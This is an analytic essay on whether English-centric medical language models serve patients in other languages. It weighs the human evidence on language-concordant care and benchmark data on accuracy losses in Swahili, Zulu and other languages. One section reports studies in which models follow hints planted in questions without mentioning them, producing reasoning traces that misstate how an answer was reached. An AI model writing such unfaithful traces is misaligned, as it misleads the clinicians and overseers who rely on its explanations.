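# English-centric training and the faithfulness of medical language models in other languages and health systems

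## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

A medical language model is a program that produces text about health, such as an answer to a patient's question, a suggested diagnosis for a doctor or a draft of a clinical note. Some are general chatbots that people use for medical questions, and others have been trained further on medical text. Most are English-centric, meaning that they are trained, tuned and tested mostly in English. Critics argue that such models therefore fail patients who speak other languages. That criticism combines several claims that need different evidence.

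An invented case shows how they differ. A mother in rural Tanzania types a question into a chatbot in Swahili. Her two-year-old has had *homa* since yesterday and had *degedege* this morning. *Homa* usually means fever. *Degedege* is an everyday word for convulsions in a young child, which in a malarial area can mean that malaria has reached the brain.

The model might misread *degedege* as shivering and answer as if the child had an ordinary fever. It might understand her but give wrong medical advice, telling her that a child who has just had a convulsion can wait at home for two days. It might give correct medical advice but name a drug that her clinic does not stock. Or it might send her to the clinic at once "because of the convulsion", when it would have sent any feverish two-year-old, with or without a convulsion. The advice in this last case is fine, but a nurse who trusted the explanation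 would wrongly conclude that the model responds to convulsions.

The made-up case uses real vocabulary that is harder to translate than a dictionary suggests. Villagers interviewed for *Recognition, Perceptions and Treatment Practices for Severe Malaria in Rural Tanzania* used *homa* and "malaria" interchangeably. In the two rural districts studied in *Obstacles to prompt and effective malaria treatment lead to low community-coverage*, people used the labels separately, calling 62% of children's fevers malaria, 22% *homa* and 7% *degedege*. So no single English word for *homa* is right everywhere. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Kenyan testers found that models misinterpreted some Swahili prompts and mixed English into their replies.

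Misreading a convulsion matters a lot here. In *Care-seeking patterns for fatal malaria in Tanzania*, De Savigny, Mayombana and colleagues (2004) traced what families had done for 320 children under five who died of malaria. In 78.7% of cases, the family had first turned to modern medicine, from a shop or a health facility. The researchers called for improvements including better recognition of danger signs at home, which is what this mother needs a chatbot to help her with.

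The four failures amount to three complaints. The first is wrong answers, which a competent doctor anywhere could identify. The second is poor local fit, meaning advice that does not match the guidelines, drugs, costs and referral routes of the place where the patient will use it. Only someone who knows the place can catch that. The third is reasoning that misrepresents either the patient, as when the meaning of *degedege* is lost, or the model, as when its explanation is false. A Swahili speaker can spot the lost meaning by reading, but nobody can spot the false explanation that way because it looks exactly like a true one.

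### How a model learns, and from how much English

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, software splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right tokens slightly more likely. A model can state a medical fact, such as the dose of a drug, because enough text made it predictable, not because someone entered it by hand. In post-training, developers use example conversations and people's ratings of rival answers to train the model to answer questions. Anything a model can say in Swahili about sick children therefore comes from Swahili text or carries over from other languages, mainly English.

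Developers' technical reports don't give a detailed breakdown of the languages in the pretraining text, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it from the models' output. They had each model write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt, ran a language-identification program on the passages, and used the mix of languages as an estimate of the mix in the pretraining text. By this estimate, English makes up 92.3% of the text for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Qwen 3, where most of the rest is Chinese. English makes up only 43.0% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

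Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, whose makers did publish a breakdown of its training data by language, and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. A rank correlation tests the order of the languages more than the percentages, so "roughly three quarters to nine tenths" is a safer reading than any of the decimals. The method also needs the raw pretrained model, so it can't be used on the leading closed systems.

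Swahili is at the other end of the scale. Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource depending on how much digital text and labelled data is available for training. One common cut-off for "low" is 0.1% of Common Crawl, and Swahili falls below it, according to *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026). The same study still puts Swahili in a middle tier because it has more ready-made datasets than Hausa. According to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of one large web corpus.

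Medical writing is even more heavily English. Hamad, Jaradat and colleagues (2024) found in *Medical research production in native languages* that 86.5% of the records in PubMed, the main index of medical research, were in English. Arabic, with 383 million native speakers, had 322 records, and Hindi had nine. Swahili was not among the 55 languages they counted. These figures give a fair idea of how little specialist medicine a model could have learned from Hindi text, although PubMed is an index, not a training corpus, and it understates some languages (China keeps large medical databases of its own).

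The English is also mostly American. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched six pretraining corpora and 21 post-training datasets for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, and the American forms were more common in every corpus and dataset. Counting spellings cannot show that the medical content is American too, but Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that institutional practices may accompany the language. For a parent in Tanzania, those practices would matter more than the spelling.

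### Reasoning traces and two meanings of "unfaithful"

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or "chain of thought", before they answer. In the invented case, the model might write that the child is two, the fever began yesterday, and a convulsion is a danger sign, so the child should be referred now. The model generates each token from all the text before it, so the written steps can shape the answer, but the model can also answer directly from the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a route in which the prompt affects the answer through the trace from a shortcut in which the prompt affects the answer directly and the trace has no effect.

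Trace faithfulness is the degree to which the written trace reflects what produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful without any visible sign. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the question, and models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. A correct answer is also weak evidence that the trace is faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step depended on earlier steps that the trace did not present as its support. On mathematical and multi-step reasoning problems, this hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. They did not test medical questions.

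Conceptual faithfulness, by contrast, is the degree to which reasoning preserves what the patient meant and the clinical concepts used where the patient is treated. *Med-CoReasoner* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfully" in roughly this sense. Its system reasons through a medical question separately in English and in the local language, then merges the concepts from both. One stated aim is that key medical concepts are "faithfully addressed across linguistic contexts".

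Writers use "unfaithful" for both kinds of failure, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a trace translates *degedege* as shivering and concludes that nothing is urgent, and the model bases its answer on that conclusion. The trace accurately records how the model reached its answer, but it mistranslates what the mother meant. Now suppose the trace correctly translates *degedege* as a convulsion, but the answer would have been the same whatever the trace contained. The translation is right, but the trace doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

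Neither property is the same as reasoning that reads well. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026), two physicians marked models' answers to 180 written cases on an 18-point scale. Fifteen of the points were for reasoning, which meant identifying the relevant findings, considering other diagnoses, and proceeding in a sensible order. This is useful to measure, but a trace could earn all fifteen points without having affected the diagnosis.

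### The argument in three premises

The criticism of English-centric training, set out as an argument, looks like this:

1. Care in the patient's language is safer.
2. English-centric models do worse in other languages than in English.
3. Faithful medical reasoning must be done in the patient's language.

Therefore, English-centric training fails patients who speak other languages.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support a modest version of the conclusion, that the mother gets less help than an English speaker would. If both hold, she can write in Swahili and get a poorer answer, or struggle to write in English without the safety of using a language she knows well.

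Premise 3 affects which remedy would work. If it is true, a model that works through the case in English will be inadequate no matter how good the translation is in either direction, and developers need models that reason well in Swahili. If it is false, accurate translation into English and back might be enough, and would be far cheaper.

Premise 3 could be false even if the other two are true. For example, a Tanzanian doctor who learned medicine in English interviews the mother in Swahili, perhaps works through the possible diagnoses in English terms, and explains the plan in Swahili. This is language-concordant care, meaning that clinician and patient speak the same language well and don't use an interpreter. It may well be safer for that reason, and a chatbot that handles Swahili badly may well be worse than one that handles it properly, but neither point requires the doctor's intermediate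 steps to be in Swahili. Gao and colleagues go further and question the need to choose between the two languages, proposing that English supply the logical structure and the local language supply terminology and guideline conventions.

A defender of premise 3 can reply that the damage happens in translation, and that once *degedege* has been translated as "shivering", good reasoning cannot recover the convulsion. That seems right, but it supports a weaker claim, that the model must *understand* the patient in her own language. The Tanzanian doctor meets that standard. The reply also concerns only conceptual faithfulness. Experiments with planted hints test trace faithfulness, so citing them in support of premise 3 raises a different issue.

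Even the modest version has gaps. The evidence for premise 1 comes from human clinicians, so applying it to software requires a further inference. Premise 2 only compares languages, so it doesn't establish whether the answer in either Swahili or English is good enough to use. Whether premise 2 holds also depends on the model. In the comparison by Bazoge and colleagues, four of five models did better in English than in French, by less than one point out of 18, while OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference. A language gap (the score in English minus the score on the same task in another language) does not by itself show that the training text caused it. None of the premises covers whether the advice fits local conditions. A model with perfect Swahili could still recommend a drug that the clinic has never stocked, so refuting all three premises would not show that the model's advice suits the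 clinic.

### Whose language, and whose health system

The argument is about the patient's language, but clinicians also use these models, and they may study or write notes in a different language. Hamad, Mustaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Decolonizing medical education*, cite a global survey in which 105 countries taught medicine in their own languages and 74, mostly in developing regions including Africa and the Arab world, taught it in a foreign one. *Impact of Language Barriers in Doctor – Patient Relationship* reports that all medical colleges in Pakistan teach in English, while many rural patients understand neither English nor Urdu. Similar differences exist in wealthier places. *Communication in Hong Kong Accident and Emergency Departments* describes emergency doctors who mostly talk to patients in Cantonese or Mandarin and write the notes in English.

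Malawian patients carry their own medical records in booklets called health passports. In *Revisiting the use and effectiveness of patient-held records in rural Malawi*, Taylor and Kazembe (2025) examined 61 pages from these booklets and found every note in English, much of it abbreviated. The ten health workers they interviewed reported that patients understood little of the notes.

An English-centric model may therefore work well for a clinician who writes notes in English but fail a patient who speaks another language. Testing the model on the notes reveals little about how it would handle the patient's own words.

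Practitioners and patients also don't divide neatly into English speakers and speakers of the national language. Tanzania trains its health workers in English, but *Health professionals' knowledge on dengue and health facility preparedness for case detection* surveyed them in Swahili, partly because they might have had trouble with English. Some patients do not speak Swahili, so even a flawless Swahili chatbot would be in a foreign language for them. In *Why don't illiterate women in rural, Northern Tanzania, access maternal healthcare?*, women who speak only Sukuma said they were afraid to go to the clinic because the staff would question them in Swahili.

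A language also does not identify a health system. Swahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, each with its own health ministry. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Spanish, in which a question may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Guidelines differ even where the science is shared. For osteoporosis, Bui and colleagues note, American guidelines combine bone density with a risk tool of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty variables on top of bone density, sex and age. Adapting advice to the language of the question can therefore still produce advice meant for the wrong country, and a model that gives the same advice in every language may be following American guidelines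 throughout.

Local fit also changes with time. Tanzania replaced chloroquine with sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine as its first-choice malaria drug in late 2001, after monitoring found that chloroquine treatment failed in 52% of cases on average. De Savigny and colleagues described this as the new policy in 2004. The policy is now long out of date, but their paper is still online and a model could learn from it.

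## Whether care in the patient's own language is safer

Premise 1 rests on studies of human doctors and their patients, nearly all in the United States and Canada. The obvious experiment would randomly assign patients to doctors who speak their language or doctors who don't. Joo, Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Language Barriers With Perioperative and Surgical Outcomes*, note that some people would consider such a trial unethical, because evidence already links a lack of interpreters to worse outcomes. So researchers mostly compare patients whose doctor happened to speak their language with patients whose doctor didn't, and adjust for other differences as well as their data allow.

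### What the systematic reviews found

Cano-Ibáñez, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2021) reviewed 15 studies with 84,750 participants in *Physician–Patient Language Discordance and Poor Health Outcomes*. They looked at outcomes such as blood sugar, length of hospital stay and cancer screening, and excluded studies that measured only subjective outcomes such as satisfaction. In eight studies, patients whose doctor did not share their language did worse on at least one outcome. In two they did better, and the other five studies found no difference.

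The results are most consistent for diabetes, where all three studies found better blood-sugar control among patients whose doctor spoke their language. In one of them, 16.1% of these patients had poorly controlled blood sugar, compared with 27.8% of the other patients. But in one study, 47% of Spanish speakers with a Spanish-speaking doctor were screened for colorectal cancer, compared with 72% of those whose doctor did not speak Spanish. Cano-Ibáñez and colleagues suggest that informed consent may be part of the reason. Some patients who could discuss a colonoscopy properly may have decided against it, so the lower screening rate could partly reflect better communication.

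The tally of eight, five and two is only a rough guide. The review classes ten of the 15 studies as retrospective cohorts, which look back through existing records, and four as randomised trials, although its criteria admitted only observational studies. It also counts any study with one bad outcome among several. The only study from outside the West, in Sri Lanka, is among the eight, but in that study shared ethnicity, not shared language, predicted whether new mothers received contraceptive counselling. The review therefore offers very little evidence relevant to Tanzania or Pakistan.

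In one Australian study in the review, heart-attack patients whose main language was not English went a median of 281 minutes from their first symptoms to the procedure that reopened the artery, compared with 203 minutes for English speakers. Once in hospital, the two groups waited about equally long (71 and 68 minutes). Most of the extra delay therefore came before patients reached hospital, when a person might now ask a chatbot whether the pain is serious.

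Two narrower reviews also have mixed findings. *Is Primary Care Patient Experience Associated with Provider-Patient Language Concordance* (Quigley, Qureshi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 American studies of primary-care patients who prefer Spanish. Seven examined language concordance, of which four had null findings and three found a better experience, such as clearer explanations or more advice on diet and exercise. All 17 studies were cross-sectional, measuring everything at one point in time, and none tested an intervention. They measured patients' experience of care, which is related to safety but isn't the same thing.

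Joo and colleagues reviewed 29 observational studies, covering 281,266 patients, that compared surgical patients with limited English to those proficient in it. Limited English was associated with poorer access to surgery in four of six studies, and with longer hospital stays in some of the 14 that measured them. Five of the six studies of deaths in hospital found no significant difference, including one with 13,716 limited-English patients, so small samples can't fully explain the result. Plausibly, surgery depends less on conversation than years of diabetes care do. The studies did not generally record what language the surgeon spoke or whether an interpreter was present, so they test the effect of a patient's limited English more than the effect of a shared language.

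### Deaths and hospital harm in Canada

Canada has unusually good data on the question because its national health survey asks people which language they speak with their regular doctor. In *Patient–physician language concordance and long-term mortality*, Reaume, Holahan and colleagues (2026) studied 50,375 people who answered the survey between 2003 and 2014 and spoke a minority language at home (English in Quebec, French in the rest of the country, or an Indigenous or other language anywhere). They linked the answers to death records through 2017. Within each language group, they compared people who spoke their home language with their doctor against those who did not.

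They report the results as hazard ratios. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still alive die at a given moment. The usual model, named after the statistician David Cox, writes a person's hazard as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that changes over time, x₁ is 1 for a patient with a language-concordant doctor and 0 for any other patient, and the remaining x's are variables such as age and smoking. The hazard ratio, exp(b₁), is the hazard with a concordant doctor divided by the hazard without one, when everything else in the model is equal. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 10 in every 1,000 patients with a discordant doctor died in a year, a ratio of 0.73 would mean that about 7 in every 1,000 otherwise similar patients with a concordant doctor died.

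The hazard ratio was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83) for speakers of other languages. For French speakers outside Quebec it was 0.89 (0.79 to 1.00), so the data are barely compatible with no difference. For English speakers in Quebec it was 1.25 (0.97 to 1.61), which is in the opposite direction but imprecise, since only about 75 people in the discordant group died. Only 35 speakers of Indigenous languages had a regular doctor who spoke their language, too few to analyse.

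Something other than language might explain the 0.73. Reaume and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, including income, education, existing illness, smoking and knowledge of English and French. They could not adjust for health literacy, how actively people look after their health, or how many minority-language services were nearby. Someone who seeks out a Punjabi-speaking doctor, for example, may also be more likely to attend check-ups. People's health also changed during the follow-up, and they may have changed doctors as a result. The researchers had no information on interpreters, so the discordant group includes both patients who had a good interpreter and patients who had none.

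The measured differences do not account for the result. Before adjustment, 8.5% of other-language speakers whose doctor spoke their language died, against 10.3% of those whose doctor did not, a ratio of about 0.83. The gap seems to have widened after adjustment, although a ratio of percentages and a hazard ratio are not quite the same measure. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that unmeasured differences explain the whole result.

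The researchers attribute the difference in deaths mainly to cardiovascular disease, reasoning that family doctors treat blood pressure and diabetes while specialists treat cancer. The causes of death only partly fit this explanation. The estimates for French speakers are consistent with it (0.82 for cardiovascular death and 0.98 for cancer). But for speakers of other languages, where the overall effect was largest, the two estimates were nearly the same (0.80 and 0.84), though only the first was statistically significant.

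Related studies mostly found effects in the same direction. *Patient-Physician Language Concordance and Cardiovascular Outcomes Among Patients With Hypertension* (Reaume, Labossière and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey to follow people with high blood pressure for five years. *Impact of patient–family physician language concordance on healthcare utilisation and mortality* (Kendall, Johnston and colleagues) studied people receiving care at home in Ontario; the figures below come from HealthDay's *Patient–Primary Care Provider Language Concordance Tied to Better Outcomes*. *Patient–physician language concordance and quality and safety outcomes* (Seale, Reaume and colleagues, 2022) examined what happened to 189,690 frail home-care patients in hospital. It reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event rather than its rate over time, but also equal 1 when there is no difference.

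| Study | Outcome | Speakers of other languages | French speakers outside Quebec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaume and colleagues, 2026 | Death from any cause | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Reaume and colleagues, 2025 | Heart attack, stroke or similar event | 0.64 | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Kendall and colleagues | Death from any cause | 0.87 | No effect |
| Seale and colleagues | Adverse event in hospital | About 0.25 | 0.64 |
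| Seale and colleagues | Death in hospital | About 0.45 | 0.76 |

These four findings are not independent, because the first two come from one survey, the other two both follow Ontario home-care patients, and the research teams overlap.

The hospital figures are suspiciously large. Seale and colleagues classed a hospital stay as concordant if doctors who spoke the patient's language provided more than half of the care, counted in days. Only 1.6% of other-language speakers, about 400 people, had concordant stays. The definition may also create part of the result, because harm could cause discordance. When a stay goes badly, more specialists get involved, and most of them won't speak the patient's language, which could move the stay into the discordant group. The researchers found no significant difference in deaths, readmissions or emergency visits in the 30 days after discharge.

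An earlier study of hospital harm, by contrast, was inconclusive. *The impact of hospital language on the rate of in-hospital harm* (Reaume, Batista and colleagues, 2020) compared Ontario hospitals that must by law offer all services in French and English with hospitals that must offer them only in English. Across 106,879 hospital stays, French speakers suffered harm in 5.93% of stays at bilingual hospitals and 6.75% at the others. After adjustment for differences between patients and between hospitals, the relative risk was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.13, so the study neither establishes a benefit nor rules out a large one. A hospital's legal status is also an unreliable measure of which language patients and staff actually spoke.

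The unadjusted figures in the same data are misleading, because they make French-speaking staff appear to put speakers of other languages at risk. These patients had a 41% higher risk of harm in bilingual hospitals than in English-speaking ones before adjustment, but a 2% lower risk after it.

If language itself helps, the benefit should be greatest for patients who have the most trouble in the majority language. The smaller effects for French speakers fit that, since 81.4% of those in the mortality study could speak both English and French. But the hypertension study tested the idea directly and found no sign that the benefit differed between people who said they knew English and people who said they did not. This counts only mildly against the language explanation, because about 80% of the other-language speakers said they knew English, and knowing enough for a conversation may not be enough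 to discuss chest pain. Shared culture, or the kind of patient who finds a doctor who speaks their language, could still explain the benefit.

Premise 1 is probably true for long-term care, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The evidence concerns people who speak a minority language in a rich country, most of whom have a regular doctor. The Sukuma-speaking women in Tanzania who feared that clinic staff would question them in Swahili are worse off, and their problem begins before they reach the clinic.

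### How a shared language might help, and what interpreters achieve

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, each with some direct support. Reaume and colleagues expect better history-taking and greater trust to lead to earlier and more accurate diagnosis. On history-taking, *Primary Care Perceptions Among Spanish-Speaking Populations* (Quiroz, Boothe and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which patients who spoke directly with their doctor in Spanish rated their chance to raise concerns at 4.91 out of 5, against 4.62 for other patients. It also cites evidence that doctors proficient in Spanish diagnose Spanish speakers more accurately than English-speaking doctors working through a professional interpreter do.

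Comprehension matters most once the patient is at home. Quiroz and colleagues describe a family that relied on an untrained interpreter and gave their child two tablespoons of a medicine instead of two teaspoons, three times the intended dose. Adherence (following the treatment and keeping appointments) also seems to improve. Patients whose primary-care doctor spoke their language made 5.2% more visits to that doctor and had 19.8% fewer hospital stays. As with the mortality data, the explanation may be that patients who keep appointments are the ones who seek out such doctors.

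*Dimensions of Trust in Health Care Experiences Among Latino Patients*, a scoping review, reports that some studies found that a shared language was enough to establish trust, while in others patients also preferred a clinician of their own background. Some patients felt that an interpreter weakened their connection with the clinician, and some doubted that the translation was accurate.

Those doubts are reasonable, but the interpreter's quality makes a large difference. Quigley and colleagues summarise a 2007 review of 28 articles in which professional interpreters reduced communication errors and improved patients' understanding and clinical outcomes. The benefit was weaker in studies that mixed professionals with ad hoc interpreters, such as relatives or untrained staff. *Relationship Between Social Determinants of Health and Domains of Care*, a paper on children with cancer, cites a study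 in which hospitalised children who consistently had an interpreter had fewer adverse events and transfers to intensive care.

Newer studies of interpreters disagree mostly because they measured different things. Two found a better patient experience, two a worse one and two no difference. The favourable results are patients' ratings of things like communication and courtesy. The unfavourable ones come from studies that examined the interpreted conversations and found that interpreters dropped or altered medical information, questions and emotional remarks. Patients may well be satisfied with an interpreted visit because they can't tell what was left out. The same would apply to a chatbot, so high user ratings are weak evidence that it has understood the user.

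### Clinicians who speak the language only partly

Garcia, Williams and colleagues (2023) warn in *Language-Concordant Care* that a doctor who speaks some Spanish isn't always better than one who speaks none. Drawing on earlier research, they report that care from a partly fluent doctor, such as one who has taken a "medical Spanish" course but never a proficiency test, can be as problematic as care through an ad hoc interpreter. Such doctors leave more out, and the conversation tends to follow the doctor's agenda instead of the patient's. Quigley and colleagues make the same comparison.

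Garcia and colleagues interviewed 11 primary-care doctors at an American health system that offers a language test by telephone. All five who called themselves fully bilingual had passed. Of the six who were partly bilingual, four had not taken the test, one had passed marginally and one had failed. A Mandarin speaker who had not taken it said that "for most things, I'm fluent enough." Several doctors worried that failing would mean they had been giving patients poor care for years. The doctor who failed was relieved, because the result made clear that an interpreter was necessary. The doctors with the most reason to take a test may be the ones who avoid it, though 11 interviews are too few to show how common any of this is.

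A model that writes good Swahili but makes medical mistakes in it may, like the partly fluent doctor, miss part of what the patient meant and answer the rest. A doctor with weak Spanish usually sounds hesitant, so the patient can repeat the point or ask for an interpreter. The model is worse in this respect because it can misread a question and still give a smooth, grammatical answer, which leaves the patient without that warning.

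Trust could make this worse. In the research that Quiroz and colleagues review, patients had more confidence in doctors who spoke better Spanish (4.84 against 4.51 out of 5). Licensed doctors mostly deserve that confidence. If people respond to software in the same way, a model's fluency will make them more likely to follow its advice, including bad advice.

The hospital remedy applies fairly well to models. An organisation that deploys a model could approve it one language at a time, after testing it in that language, and send patients to a human in languages where it has not passed. The doctors complained that their own test made them respond to a recording, which one of them compared to "speaking into the void", and gave them no chance to check what the other person meant. A test that gives a model single, fully stated questions has the same weakness.

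### From doctors to software

A more basic problem with applying the human studies to models is that patients in both groups saw a qualified doctor, so medical competence presumably stayed roughly the same while the language varied. When the Tanzanian mother switches from English to Swahili, she can express herself, but an English-centric model may also give worse medical advice. The Canadian data don't show whether switching is worth it, which depends on how much worse the particular model performs in Swahili. The human studies also compare one doctor with another, whereas her alternative to the chatbot may be a shopkeeper or nobody.

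The mechanisms do not all carry over to a model either. A patient can give a model, as she can a doctor, a fuller history in her own language, provided the model understands it and asks sensible follow-up questions. She is also more likely to understand the answer. But the benefits of seeing the same doctor for years, such as more check-ups and better-controlled blood pressure, may depend on a relationship that a chatbot does not provide. The evidence is therefore a reason to want a model that understands patients and answers them well in their own language, but it does not support any particular estimate of how many deaths such a model would prevent.

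The Canadian survey has no bearing on the language in which the model reasons, because it recorded the language people spoke with their doctor but not the language the doctor thought in. Some of the doctors who spoke their patients' language may well have worked through cases in English, like the Tanzanian doctor who trained in it, and the measured benefits would include those to their patients.

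A defender of premise 3 can reply that a misunderstanding during reasoning, such as translating *degedege* as "shivering", is also a communication failure. On this view, reasoning in English is like having a hidden interpreter in every consultation, and research shows that interpreters can lose much of the meaning.

The mistake would matter, but the comparison with an interpreter is only partly apt. A doctor who works through an interpreter never gets the patient's own words in a form the doctor can use. A system that machine-translates the question and discards the original has the same limitation. A model that reads the Swahili directly still has *degedege* in its input while it writes English reasoning, and can in principle refer back to it. Studies of doctors can't show whether models do so reliably.

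## Measuring how much accuracy a model loses outside English

Premise 2, that English-centric models do worse in other languages, is easier to test than premise 1. A researcher can ask the same model the same question in English and in Swahili and compare the answers, without matching patients or recruiting doctors. The loss varies widely between models. In recent tests, the strongest models lose a point or two in Spanish or Swedish, while some others lose fifty points in Zulu. Faults in the tests cause part of the measured loss.

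### An early comparison

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 2,070 health questions that had expert-curated answers, asking each in English and in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi translation. The study then used GPT-3.5 to compare each of its own answers with the expert one. By this measure, 0.5% of its English answers contradicted the expert answer, compared with 1.4% in Spanish, 3.2% in Chinese and 5.4% in Hindi. On the largest of the three question sets, GPT-3.5 also rated its answer more comprehensive and appropriate than the expert's for 1,013 of 1,134 questions in English, but for only 575 in Hindi.

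The researchers also asked each question ten times. The answers varied more from one attempt to the next outside English, and consistency scores were up to 50.5% lower in Hindi.

The grader in this study was the same model whose Hindi was in doubt. Jin and colleagues recognized this risk and asked medical experts to check 103 grades in each language. The experts agreed with about 94% of the grades in English and 95% in Spanish, but only 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese. The researchers could recruit only one expert for Hindi. The order of the languages is therefore probably right, but the Hindi and Chinese percentages are less reliable.

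GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the gap has since shrunk to a few points for the strongest models in the more widely spoken languages. Researchers needed better tests to show this convincingly.

### What a fair comparison needs

When both languages use the same questions, the language gap equals

gap = (questions right only in English − questions right only in the other language) ÷ all questions

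Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and in Swahili. It gets 80 right in both languages, eight right only in English and five right only in Swahili. Its accuracy is 88% in English and 85% in Swahili, a gap of three points, but it got 13 questions right in only one language. A small gap means that the model makes about as many errors in one language as in the other, so Swahili and English speakers may still get different answers to the same question.

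The formula works only if the questions are the same in every language. *Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning* reports that five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not consistently score highest in English, and that the pattern depended on the dataset. But one of its two benchmarks (fixed question sets with agreed answers), XMedBench, doesn't use the same questions in every language, according to *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A model could score higher in Chinese on XMedBench because the Chinese questions were easier.

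Testing a model on the same questions in different languages usually means translating them, and a bad translation lowers the score of a model that would have understood a good one. Whoever checks the translation has to know how clinicians write in that language. A Thai clinician told Chen and colleagues that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai version, so doctors keep the English. A question translated entirely into Thai could therefore be correct but look strange to a Thai doctor. A Japanese clinician preferred Japanese for most terms but English for tests such as CT and MRI.

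A model can pick the right letter in a Swahili multiple-choice exam without being able to write a Swahili paragraph that a patient could follow, so a test should include some questions that the model has to answer in its own words. Researchers should also publish a score for each language, because an average over nine languages can hide a large drop in accuracy in one of them.

### HealMed: the same thousand items in nine languages

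The benchmark in *HealMed*, published in August 2026, comes closest to meeting these requirements. The team machine-translated 1,000 English items from nine existing datasets into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts fluent in both languages then reviewed each translation, with the second checking the first one's corrections. The work took two years and involved 23 physicians and medical experts. None of the 23 lists an affiliation in Africa, so the Swahili and Zulu may be correct but differ from what a nurse in Tanzania or South Africa would write.

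In each language there are 300 multiple-choice questions, 400 open questions, and 300 inference items, in which the model reads two statements and decides whether the first supports or contradicts the second (half of these items also allow "neither"). Chen and colleagues ran 14 models on the multiple-choice and inference items, counting two modes of one model separately. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by this much compared with English:

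| Language | Mean loss against English, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

Few of the models were close to the average in the last two rows. Eight of the 14 lost at least ten points in Swahili, and nine lost at least twenty in Zulu. The five proprietary models, which their developers keep on their own servers, lost much less.

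Chen and colleagues report a second measure, the difference between a model's mean score in the six higher-resource languages and its mean in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. This difference was 1.9 to 5.5 points for the proprietary models and 9.7 to 26.8 points for the other nine. The measure slightly understates the gap for the weaker models. Thai counts as lower-resource, but these models score about as well in it as in Japanese and Chinese, which raises the lower-resource average.

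A single average misleads because it hides how much accuracy a model loses in some languages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Google's Gemma-3-27B scored almost the same over all nine languages, at 65.0% and 65.3%. Six of the nine are higher-resource languages, so they make up two thirds of the average. Qwen scored about 74% in those six and 47% in the other three, a difference of 26.8 points. Gemma scored about 69% and 59%, a difference of 9.7 points.

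HealMed's full results allow the same comparison language by language. These are averages over the six multiple-choice and inference datasets, in percent:

| Model | All nine languages | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 78.6 |
| o4-mini | 84.1 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 77.6 |
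| GPT-5.4 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 72.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.3 | 70.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 45.3 | 25.7 |

Qwen scored six points higher than Gemma in English but 16 points lower in Swahili, so the better choice for a clinic depends on which language it uses. Four of the five proprietary models scored higher in Zulu than either Qwen or Gemma did in English. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 72.6% in Zulu, between Gemma's and Qwen's English scores.

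The differences among the top five rows deserve less weight. Each multiple-choice dataset contributes only 75 questions per language, and each model answered once. Chance could move a model's average in one language by about three points either way, so GPT-5.4's loss of 1.6 points in Swahili may not be a real loss. Its loss of 5.7 points in Zulu is less likely to be due to chance, and so is Claude Sonnet 5's loss of 13.2.

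The size of a gap also depends on how well a model can do by guessing. On HeadQA, a set of Spanish specialist-exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 80.0% in English to 9.3% in Zulu. On BioNLI, which offers only two options, it fell from 75.3% to 58.7%, about 9 points above what random guessing would score. Its Zulu score on HeadQA is worse than random guessing among four or five options. Many of its Zulu replies were probably not a usable letter, which counts as a wrong answer but isn't quite the same failure as not knowing the medicine.

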